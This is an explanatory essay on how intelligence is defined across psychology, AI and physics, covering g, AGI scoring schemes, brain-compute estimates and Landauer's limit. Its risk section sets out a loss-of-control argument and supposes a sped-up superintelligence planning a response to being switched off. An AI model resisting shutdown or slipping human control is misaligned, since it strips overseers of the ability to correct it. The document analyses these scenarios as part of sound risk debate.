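# What Intelligence Is: Definitions from Biology, Cognitive Science and AI, and Whether Thermodynamics Bears on AI Risk

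## What a definition of intelligence is for, and the physics needed to judge one

Intelligence, in everyday speech, is the capacity to learn, reason and solve problems. Psychologists, biologists, computer scientists and physicists have each given the word a technical meaning, but their definitions differ. Some define it as a score on a test, others as success at reaching goals, the problem-solving of any living thing, or a particular way of using energy. The choice of definition matters outside the study of minds because many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), including forecasts of human extinction, concern machines "more intelligent" than people, and the forecasters often mean different things by that phrase.

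In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly over the word "intelligence". LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is itself specialised. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly because they lack the memory to search the tree of possible moves. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that a brain is general because its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Much of what the two men said is compatible, although the headline of The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* suggests a direct clash. LeCun was talking about what brains can do with the memory they have, while Hassabis was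 talking about what a brain could learn without that limit.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, attributes much of the disagreement about AI's future to terminology rather than evidence. That is probably right about the chess exchange. It is less convincing where people disagree about whether intelligence comes in amounts at all, which agreeing on definitions will not settle. Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, placed the village idiot and Einstein very close together on a single scale, with a great deal of room above them both. The philosopher Tim Crane told Arnold (2026), in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, that no such scale exists. Crane considers "intelligent" a word of appraisal, like "moral" or "rational", and he concludes that there can be no superintelligence either.

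### Four kinds of definition

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers 71 definitions, the largest set the two AI researchers knew of. Of these, 18 come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter thought the definitions differed less than they appeared to. The entries often described intelligence as a property that an individual has in dealing with its surroundings, that is related to success at some goal, and that depends on coping with different goals and settings.

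The entries still differ on what counts as intelligent. Every surviving bacterium qualifies under the World Book Encyclopedia's definition, "the ability to adapt to the environment", but none does under the psychologist Lewis Terman's, "the ability to carry on abstract thinking".

Nearly all of the 71 definitions are verbal. They explain "intelligence" using other words, such as "understand" and "learn well", that are often no clearer. A test replaces the explanation with a procedure. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence this way in 1923, as what the tests test. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, points out that Boring knew how narrow this was and defended it only as a starting point. Researchers can score a test, but only for creatures able to take it.

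A formal measure is a mathematical function that assigns a number to any system that fits its framework. Legg and Hutter went on to define one as a weighted average of an agent's performance over all computable tasks. It applies to everything from flies to chatbots, but nobody can compute it exactly. Other researchers look for a physical quantity that an instrument could in principle measure, such as operations per second, energy in joules, or a change in entropy. Measuring such a quantity is easier than showing that it has anything to do with intelligence.

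### What a good definition must do

No experiment can show that a definition is true, so we need another way to choose between definitions. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) uses one from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced the same problem with "probability". Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a loose everyday concept with an exact one for scientific use. The replacement can be more or less satisfactory, but not right or wrong. He judged replacements by their similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness (how many general laws one can state with them) and simplicity.

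Similarity rules out defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, however exact that would be, but the match with ordinary usage need not be perfect. "Fish" once included whales, and zoologists were right to exclude them because the narrower concept supported more laws. Carnap concluded that people arguing about probability were using two separate concepts, degree of confirmation and long-run frequency, and that no broader concept covered both. "Intelligence" may also refer to separate concepts that no broader one covers.

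Goldfeder and colleagues have a stricter list, requiring a definition to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable. They reject Legg and Hutter's measure as infeasible because no finite system could do well at all computable tasks. This is a fair objection to using it as a target for engineers, but not to using it as a measure, since a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top of it.

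Four requirements matter most for a definition of intelligence used to judge whether machines could become dangerously intelligent. It has to cover both organisms and machines; in *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) ask that it not depend on any particular senses, environment or hardware. It has to exclude hurricanes, because calling a storm intelligent departs too far from what the word means. It has to give meaning to comparisons such as "more intelligent than a human". And it has to predict something that nobody built into it. These requirements can conflict. Legg and Hutter remark that if intelligence were measured by number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. That measure covers all living things and makes them easy to compare, but the result is absurd.

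### Six test cases

A computation is a process in which a system's physical states stand for symbols and change according to a rule, so that an input yields an output. An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Here, a goal is an outcome that an agent's actions keep bringing about from different starting points and despite disturbances. This definition doesn't require the agent to want the outcome, so it can apply to machines and microbes.

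A thermostat fits all three. It compares the temperature of a room with a setting and switches the heating on or off. Few people would call it intelligent, so a definition that gives it any score should give it a very low one.

A hurricane resembles an organism in some ways. It draws heat from warm seawater, keeps its shape for days while the air and water in it come and go, and dies out when it crosses land and loses that source of heat. But it has no sensor or memory, and it does not steer towards warm water.

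The bacterium *Escherichia coli* steers toward food as it swims. It senses whether the concentration of food has risen over the last few seconds, and changes direction less often if it has. Unlike a thermostat, it also builds and repairs its own body. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell that spreads over a surface in search of food. It has no neurons, but it can find short routes through a maze. Biologists disagree about whether to call either organism intelligent.

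A giant lookup table could in principle store a sensible answer to every question. Nobody will build one, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of 20 words, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. The table is useful as a thought experiment because it separates performance from process. It would answer as well as an expert, but only by finding the right entry and printing it.

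The last case is a present-day language-model agent. Developers train a large neural network to predict text, train it further on tasks, and then run it in a loop in which it reads the result of its last action, chooses another and operates software tools until the job is finished. LeCun denies that language models are intelligent. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports his view that intelligence lies in solving new problems without prior training, not in accumulated knowledge. That standard is reasonable, but the models do not obviously fail it, since a new proof is hard to count as accumulated knowledge. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) includes among recent AI results a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time.

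### The second law, free energy and the two entropies

Several accounts of intelligence appeal to thermodynamics, and judging them requires a little knowledge of it. Thermodynamic entropy is a physical quantity, in joules per kelvin, that measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a system's observed state. If there are W equally likely arrangements, the entropy is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with anything else, does not fall. Cream mixes into coffee and does not unmix because the mixed arrangements far outnumber the unmixed ones.

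Bacteria, hurricanes and computers are open systems, meaning that energy or matter flows through them. The entropy of an open system can fall as long as the entropy of its surroundings rises by at least as much. *E. coli*, for example, takes in sugar and gives off heat and waste, which raise the entropy of its surroundings. A living thing can therefore stay orderly without violating the second law of thermodynamics, just as a refrigerator can stay cold.

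An open system needs free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work at a given temperature. For a system at fixed temperature and volume, it is F = U − TS, total energy minus temperature times entropy. A lake holds an enormous amount of heat, but an engine at the same temperature as the lake can get no work out of it. Petrol and sugar are useful because, together with oxygen, they are far from equilibrium. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) describes a computer, too, as an engine that turns free energy into waste heat and mathematical work.

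Shannon entropy is different from thermodynamic entropy, though their formulas are confusingly similar. It is the average uncertainty of a probability distribution, in bits: H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a toss of a two-headed coin has zero. The outcomes can be anything, including words or election results, and need not involve heat.

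A pack of cards shows that Shannon entropy and thermodynamic entropy can change independently. You know the order of a new pack, so the Shannon entropy of the order is zero. A thorough shuffle raises it to log₂(52!), or about 226 bits. If you then look through the pack and memorise it, the entropy drops back to zero for you but stays at 226 bits for everyone else, although the cards haven't changed. Warming the pack by one degree raises its thermodynamic entropy by roughly 0.4 joules per kelvin but doesn't change anyone's uncertainty about the order. Converted into physical units, the 226 bits from the shuffle come to about 2 × 10^-21 joules per kelvin, some 10^20 times less than the effect of the warming. So an argument that goes from "intelligence reduces uncertainty" to "intelligence fights the second law" switches from Shannon entropy to thermodynamic entropy without justification.

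The conversion is valid only when the probabilities range over the microscopic arrangements of a physical system. One bit then corresponds to k ln 2 of thermodynamic entropy.

### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer applied this to computer memory. Erasing a bit means setting it to a standard value, say 0, whatever it held before. Two possible states become one, so the entropy of the memory falls by k ln 2. By the second law, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least that much. Heat Q released into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, so Q must be at least kT ln 2. This minimum is Landauer's limit, roughly 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit at 300 kelvin, which is about room temperature. The same argument is the usual answer to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts molecules to get around the second law. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics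 of Computation* (2025) puts the energy consumption of modern computers at a billion times the limit, though any such multiple depends on what counts as an operation.

People often leave out the limit's conditions. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) gives the figure for a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the bit is 0 nine times out of ten, its Shannon entropy is only 0.47 bits, and the minimum heat falls in proportion. Erasing the bit in a finite time releases additional heat, and the bound on that additional heat grows as the time gets shorter.

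More important for arguments about AI, Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information, not for computation as such. *Dissipative Learning* (2026) recounts how Charles Bennett showed that a computer could in principle avoid this energy use by working reversibly, so that every output can be traced back to a unique input. The notebook entry *Landauer's Principle* (2016) calls the principle "somewhat disputed", and some theorists have described schemes in which erasure uses up angular momentum instead of energy. Even on the standard reading, the minimum is kT ln 2 per erased bit, whether the bit belonged to a proof or to noise.

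### Superintelligence and the argument for risk

Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence, the usual one, covers any mind that far outperforms people at cognitive work "in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, 2026). It does not specify which people, or how many. Genewein and colleagues, a group mostly at Google DeepMind that includes Legg and Hutter, set the bar at large collectives of experts. Their example is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because people with unlimited technology could build a superintelligence first and ask it for the answer. A program that is superhuman only at Go does not qualify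 under either definition.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, imagining a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same.

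How fast this would go depends on how strongly ability feeds back into its own growth. If ability grows at a constant percentage rate, the growth is exponential. If the percentage rate itself rises with ability, the growth can be hyperbolic, and the simplest equation for that, dx/dt = ax², reaches infinity at a finite date, which nothing physical does. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to turn the curve into an S well before then, and say that nobody knows at what level it would flatten. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object more basically that unless intelligences can be ranked along a line, there is no quantity to explode. A defender of the explosion argument can answer by measuring something narrower, such as the speed of AI research.

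The argument that AI endangers humanity takes four steps.

1. Capability: people will build superintelligent systems.
2. Goals: those systems will pursue goals, and the goals may differ from the ones their developers intended.
3. Conflict: in pursuing them, the systems will take or damage things that people need.
4. Loss of control: people will be unable to stop or correct systems so much more intelligent than themselves.

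An intelligence explosion is not one of the steps. It would make the first step happen sooner and leave less time to deal with the others, but slow progress could lead to the same outcome.

LeCun objects to the step from capability to conflict. He sees intelligence as the ability to predict the consequences of actions and to plan with those predictions, and he says that being intelligent is different from wanting to dominate. That is true, and it defeats any argument that assumes intelligence brings a will to power. The argument above doesn't assume this. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, saw the danger in indifference rather than malice, because humans need scarce resources to survive and an AI might have other uses for them.

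The fourth step also requires more than a high score. The system must be better than people at the skills that control depends on, such as computer security, persuasion and long-range planning, because a system that surpassed every mathematician could still be easy to switch off. Bostrom's "virtually all domains" includes these skills by definition, so much of the dispute about the fourth step is about whether anyone will build the system described in the first step. Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

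## Intelligence as measured mental ability

In a 1923 article in *The New Republic*, Boring defined intelligence as what the tests test. His definition described how psychologists already worked, using tests that predicted how well children would do at school without an agreed theory of what the tests measured. Physicists had similarly built thermometers long before anyone knew what heat was.

An IQ score is a rank. A test publisher gives the test to a large sample of people, then sets the scale so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. Someone with an IQ of 130 has outscored about 98% of people of the same age. The scale has no unit and no zero, so that person is not 30% more intelligent than average. The scale also has a practical upper limit, because only one person in 76 billion would reach an IQ of 200 and about 8 billion people are alive. In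 2017, Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, predicted that computers would reach an IQ of 10,000, a score that has no meaning on this scale.

### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Later researchers found the same pattern across many tests, populations and cultures, as Krakauer recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). The table below gives invented but typical correlations between four tests. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise exactly in step, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

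| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Pattern puzzles | Digit recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Pattern puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit recall | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Spearman explained such tables by assuming that each score combines a general ability, g, with something specific to the test: score = a × g + s. The number a is the test's loading and varies between tests. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For vocabulary, a² = (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64, so its loading is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for the puzzles and 0.5 for digit recall. These four loadings reproduce all six correlations. Four loadings can't do this for every possible set of six correlations, and they fit real tables less closely.

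Krakauer uses a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. That sum captures 57% of the variation in the invented table, and Krakauer puts the usual figure for real tests at 40 to 60%. He also reports that g-scores from separately constructed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and that g predicts performance at work, years of education and health. Nobody built those predictions into the tests, so psychologists have good reason to use g.

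These correlations don't prove that g is a single thing in the head. Krakauer separates psychometric g, a statistical pattern, from psychological g, a cause of the pattern such as Spearman's "mental energy" or fast neurons. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern can appear without such a cause. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random selection of them: 640 for vocabulary, 490 for arithmetic, 360 for the puzzles and 250 for digit recall. Vocabulary and arithmetic will share about 314 skills by chance, so their correlation will be 314 / √(640 × 490), or 0.56. The same calculation for the other pairs gives exactly the correlations in the table above, even though Thomson's model includes no general ability.

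Other psychologists have proposed network models. In the mutualism model of Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006), abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, which make lessons easier to follow. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway (2016) suggest that most tests draw on overlapping processes, such as those that control attention. On these accounts, g summarises performance across tests but does not cause it.

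The disagreement matters for machines. If g were one physical property, such as processing speed, an engineer might raise all of a machine's abilities at once by increasing that property. If g comes from overlapping skills or from the way children develop, a machine with a different design and history may not have anything like g.

### A hierarchy of abilities and some agreed definitions

Most modern intelligence tests follow the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges abilities in three layers. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises one version, with g at the top, 16 broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), comprehension-knowledge (what a person has learned from their culture), short-term memory and processing speed. The theory merges earlier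 models, and John Horn, one of the psychologists it is named after, never accepted that g exists.

Psychologists have also tried to agree on a definition in words. In December 1994, during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book about IQ, class and race in the United States, Linda Gottfredson published a statement in *The Wall Street Journal* signed by 52 researchers. They called intelligence "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning from experience. In 1996, an American Psychological Association task force led by Ulric Neisser gave a similar list, adding adaptation to the environment. It was more cautious, noting that two dozen theorists recently asked to define intelligence had given two dozen different definitions. Such lists describe educated people quite well but don't provide a rule for deciding whether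 something an octopus or a computer can do belongs on them.

Robert Sternberg, a psychologist at Cornell, thinks that intelligence tests reward analytical skill at the expense of creative and practical skill. His theory of adaptive intelligence (2019) defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's surroundings, or to change them, in ways that serve both oneself and the common good. He notes that average IQ scores rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century, while people went on damaging the climate they depend on. His complaint about how societies use IQ is reasonable, but his definition is awkward for judging machines. A system that harmed people very competently would not count as intelligent, even though it would do just as much harm.

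In 2024 Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai proposed defining intelligence in both people and machines as the maximal capacity to achieve novel goals successfully, through perception and cognition in people and through computation in machines. "Maximal" refers to best effort rather than everyday performance. "Novel" is the most important term because it separates intelligence from achievement. A student who has memorised the answers to an exam has shown achievement, and so has a model that was trained on the questions. Gignac and Szodorai concluded that the AI systems of the time showed achievement and expertise more than intelligence. Their definition is sound, but the conclusion is hard to extend to models that now prove new theorems.

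### A score for machines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly the range of abilities that a person has. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes this measurable by turning the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory into a scoring scheme. To count as AGI, a system must "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The scheme gives ten points to each of ten mental abilities and leaves out physical abilities, such as movement and touch.

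| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The storage items test, for example, whether the system can recall what a user discussed with it the day before. Both models also lost points on retrieval for making things up. One sample question is about Napoleon's South African campaign, which never took place.

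*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that a fixed list stops a developer from claiming success on a favourable subset, because nobody can narrow the list after seeing the results. It also finds two gaps in the scheme, which does not require a system to cope with new kinds of conditions and leaves open whether a system that needs careful prompting should pass.

A third gap, which matters more for questions about superintelligence, is that the scale stops at the well-educated adult. GPT-5 scored the full ten points in mathematics in 2025, and a model that surpassed every living mathematician would score the same. A low total also does not imply safety. Hendrycks and colleagues list kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including systems able to create a pandemic pathogen or carry out a sophisticated cyberattack on a power grid.

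Adding up the points also lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend publishing the whole profile: a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would in effect have amnesia. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter formula, the generalised mean:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

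Here the s's are the scores for the separate abilities. With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and at p = 0, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, a single zero makes the overall score zero. Scores of 100 and 0 have the same ordinary average as two scores of 50, but their geometric mean is 0 rather than 50. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. By this measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. He puts GPT-5's ordinary average at 58%.

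GPT-5's score of 24% depends partly on an arbitrary choice. Fourati's formula breaks down when a score is zero, so he replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. If he had used one hundredth, GPT-5 would have scored about 36%, yet a test can hardly distinguish a millionth of human memory from a hundredth. His objection to averaging still holds, but it is a better argument for reporting the profile of scores than for any particular replacement for the total.

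None of these figures describes current AI. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd guessed that a later model, GPT-5.4, would do better, especially on memory, but would fall short of 100%. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gave a 50% chance that AI would score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The research group Epoch AI tracks newer models on a different index, which has no fixed maximum. GPT-4 scores 126 on it and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162. The increase shows large progress, but it can't be converted into a percentage of human ability.

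### Do human tests measure the same thing in a machine?

Psychologists can use vocabulary as a sign of reasoning ability because people learn most words by working out their meaning from context, so someone who knows many words is probably good at reasoning. A large vocabulary is much weaker evidence of reasoning ability in a language model, which has processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and a test that is valid for people may not be valid for a system that learned differently.

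Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, published six principles for testing AI models in 2026. She had presented them in a lecture, written up as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. She advises borrowing from psychologists who study animals and babies, because they have long had to test minds that may work differently from their own. Her example is Clever Hans, a German horse that tapped out the answers to sums. In 1904 an official study judged his abilities genuine. Three years later Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reading the questioner's face, and that he failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight.

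Mitchell and Martha Lewis ran a comparable check on GPT-3 and later GPT models, which had done well on puzzles of the form "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" They shuffled the alphabet and gave the new order with each puzzle. People did about as well as before, but the models did much worse. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a similar weakness in arithmetic problems. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The total is 190 regardless of their size. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that adding irrelevant details like this made every model they tested do substantially worse.

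Mitchell's principles can also count in a model's favour. Babies under nine months don't search for a hidden toy, and Jean Piaget concluded that they don't know it still exists. Later psychologists suspected that the babies knew but could not yet plan the search. Similarly, Mitchell's group found that some models stated the correct rule for a visual puzzle but failed to solve it because they misjudged the size of the grid.

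Krakauer asked whether AI models have a g factor, as humans do. He treated 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 as test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests. Among the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, a single component explained 90% of the variation in scores, far more than in humans. This is probably because newer models are better at nearly everything, just as ten-year-olds outperform five-year-olds on every test when scores aren't adjusted for age. When Krakauer analysed shorter periods separately, the component's share fell from 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for those from late 2024 onwards, though the last group had only four models.

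The models in these studies are now old. The best evidence on current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 544 questions that a group at Google designed to be easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98% of questions right on a single try. But to pass a family, a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, and the same five passed only 86% of families on average. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. With extra reasoning time, one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, improved its pass rate on families by 42 points in mathematics and algorithms but by only 3 in vision.

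The human volunteers took about a minute per question and got 91% right on a single try, less than the best models. They saw only one question from each family, so nobody knows how often a person would get all 16 right, or whether people are more reliable than the models.

The more important finding for the validity of human tests is that people and models found different kinds of question hard. Across 19 categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, and did well on counting objects, where the models were weak. The selection of questions probably exaggerates this difference, because each question had to make at least one model fail. A logic puzzle that a model gets wrong has to be tricky, which makes it harder for people as well, whereas a model can miscount keys bunched on a ring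 in an ordinary photograph. Even so, the assumption that a system good at deduction can also count, which holds for most people, would be wrong for many models.

Current models are uneven even within vision. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra took sole first place in 11 of 21 visual abilities but did worse than Qwen 3.8 Max at perceiving colour. A list of scores for separate abilities is therefore a better guide to what a model can do than a single total.

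### The six test cases

Of the six test cases, only the lookup table and the language-model agent can take a mental test. The thermostat and the hurricane get no score, which seems right, but *E. coli* and the slime mould get none either. A definition based on test scores therefore cannot distinguish a bacterium that steers towards food from a hurricane, which doesn't steer towards anything. Psychologists never meant their tests for bacteria, but a general definition of intelligence has to make this distinction.

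The lookup table gets full marks. If each entry covers the whole conversation so far, including yesterday's, the table passes even the memory items that GPT-5 failed. A tester can safely infer that a person who answers correctly is thinking, because nobody could memorise the whole table. Nothing in the test itself rules out such a table. This might not matter to someone worried about what a machine can do, since a table of correct instructions for breaking into computers would be as dangerous as an expert who gave the same instructions.

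The agent's score depends on what the tester counts as part of the agent. The bare GPT-5 stored nothing from one day to the next, but an agent that keeps notes in a file can look up what its user wanted yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". Their main example is feeding a model huge amounts of text at once to make up for its lack of lasting memory. This is expensive and fails on tasks that take weeks, and these limits are a good reason to measure the underlying ability separately. But people also rely on written notes, and anyone trying to predict what an agent will accomplish should test it with its notes.

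## Intelligence as computational power

A mental test can't compare a person with a system that can't take the test. Counting operations avoids this problem, because anything that computes carries out some number of elementary steps per second. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on two numbers.

People make two claims about computation and intelligence. The strong claim is that intelligence is computation, so a system that carries out more operations is more intelligent. The weak claim is that computation is the main input to intelligence, so more computation usually increases ability if the software is suitable. Few researchers would defend the strong claim in that form, but forecasts that convert the world's computer chips into a number of human minds come close to assuming it.

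### How many operations is a brain worth?

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought the growth of computing power would determine how soon intelligent machines arrived. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain. He started with the retina because engineers had already written robot vision programs that did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. The programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions per second.

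Moravec checked this figure against chess in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because he had no independent reason to choose a thirtieth. His hardware forecast held up better. He expected cheap machines to reach the required power in the 2020s, and by 2020 a chip that performed about 10^14 FLOP per second cost around $10,000.

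Ray Kurzweil extended the comparison to all of humanity in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. AI Impacts reconstructs his argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil put the combined power of all living human brains at 10^26 operations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s, when the world would be spending at least a trillion dollars a year on computers. One year's production would then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and he dated the "singularity", a profound break in human history, to 2045. AI Impacts objects that the calculation doesn't explain why the break should come when computers have a billion times human capacity rather than when they match it. Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", and expected brain scans to reveal the software in time. The AI software developed since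 then came mostly from training neural networks on text and owes little to brain scans.

The most careful estimate is in Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which he consulted more than 30 experts. His main method is to count the signals between neurons. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. If modelling the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, modelling them all takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, and he put the probability that more than 10^21 would be needed below 10%.

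These are estimates of how much computing power would be enough with the right software, which Carlsmith warned could be very hard to create. Neuroscientists had mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* by 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. Other estimates are much higher. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers argued for at least 10^21 FLOP per second, which he thought would put the brain's algorithms out of reach this century. *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* treats the question as open.

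The number of brains a set of chips equals depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom's shipments of one family of AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 were equivalent to 2 million Nvidia H100s. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, so the shipments total about 2 × 10^21 FLOP per second. That equals two million brains on Carlsmith's middle estimate and two brains on Dettmers's, though neither comparison shows what the chips can do.

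### Thinking faster

If a computer could run a humanlike mind, a faster computer could run it faster. Bostrom called the result a speed superintelligence. *Speed superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo, defines it as a system that does what a typical human mind can do, "but much faster". In a 2009 essay for the website Edge, Bostrom wrote that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. A mind sped up that much would do a year's thinking in 32 seconds. If its operators took an hour to decide whether to switch it off, it would have the equivalent of 114 years to plan a response.

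Speed is not interchangeable with other kinds of computing power. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, compares one person working at ten times normal speed with ten people working side by side, which amounts to the same quantity of thought. The sped-up person finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but the ten people find it only a little sooner than one person at normal speed would. Speed also doesn't shorten steps that depend on the outside world, such as waiting for cells to grow. Nor does it improve the quality of the thinking, so a dog's mind running a million times faster would probably still never prove a theorem. Bostrom suggested that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter even more than speed.

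### The evidence that more computation helps

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found a regular relationship between training computation and a language model's prediction error. With model size and data chosen well, the error was proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the computation used, so ten times the computation reduced the error by about 11%. The relationship held over many orders of magnitude, and developers increased training computation in the expectation that it would continue. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and outside estimates for GPT-4 are near 2 × 10^25. Developers could use the relationship to forecast how well a model would predict the next word, but not which abilities would come with better prediction.

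Developers have since put more computation into inference, the work that a model does while answering. The first reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capabilities index has since risen by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. Some of this difference comes from changes in how developers trained the reasoning models, rather than from longer answers. Extra reasoning also helps with some tasks more than others. When Kelly and colleagues gave a model more time to reason, it improved far more in mathematics than in vision.

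Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) states the weak claim, calling the scaling of computation "the key to AI progress", though it also counts algorithms and data as important. AI companies spend as if they agree. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. The companies could be wrong, but the weak claim has so far been a good guide to which systems would improve.

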